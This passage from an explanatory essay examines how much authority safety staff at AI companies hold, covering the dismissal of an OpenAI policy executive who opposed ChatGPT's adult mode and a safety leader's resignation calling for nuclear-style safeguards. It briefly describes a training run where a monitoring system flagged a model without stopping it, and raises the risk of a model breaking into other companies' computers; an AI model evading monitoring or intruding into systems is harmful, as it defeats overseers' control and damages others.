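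In the exchange, at least one of the AI safety researchers Orr wanted to recruit considered misuse a poor use of their time, and even a commenter who defended the work preferred the alignment team by default. If such views were common among people already working on AI safety, Anthropic's emphasis on misuse probably came more from its policy and products than from their views.

### How much authority the staff had

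Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy and led the team that writes the rules for using its products. She had previously worked at Palantir and Meta, according to flyingpenguin's *OpenAI so Desperate to Pump Erotica It Fired Staff Who Objected*, a blog post fiercely critical of OpenAI. Brian Fishman and John Buckley joined the same OpenAI team in 2026.

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would allow sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it. She also thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

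OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, as TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* also reported. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised there. The evidence behind the accusation is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and her objection to the product does not prove that OpenAI dismissed her for it.

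OpenAI shelved the adult mode indefinitely two months later, after objections from staff, advisers and investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company's age-estimation software was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests, so Beiermeister's worry about teenagers was well founded. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out.

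Her influence on the outcome is less clear. The launch had slipped past its original date of December 2025 before she left, and her objections may have contributed to the delay, but she did not have the authority to stop the project herself. The Next Web suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

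David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, one of the company's most important safety policies, though he has no known background in platform moderation or attack research. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had been a visiting scientist at Cornell and had taught at Apple's internal university, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

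Robinson resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The company calls this approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards when it finds them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson argued that failures grow as models become more capable, and that labs should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning.

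His criticism also applies to trust and safety teams at platforms, which usually learn about new abuse after it happens, then write a rule and train a classifier. This is tolerable when a company can remove a post or restore an account, but much less suitable when a model can break into another company's computers before anyone notices. One of Robinson's examples was a later failure during training, when OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alarm.

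Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns or helping a financial system grow without collapsing. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He could not have known the background of everyone at a large company, but he worked on 12 launches, so people with such experience probably had little part in them. By his account, staff were so busy with one launch after another that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes.

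OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reported that, in the same week as the essay, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its own safety tests. Safety staff or their tests could therefore still stop a release, although Robinson's complaint was about the pace of the whole company.

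OpenAI fired three safety researchers that month in a separate case, accusing them of leaking information. The researchers said their firing would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Robinson had already concluded that pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.
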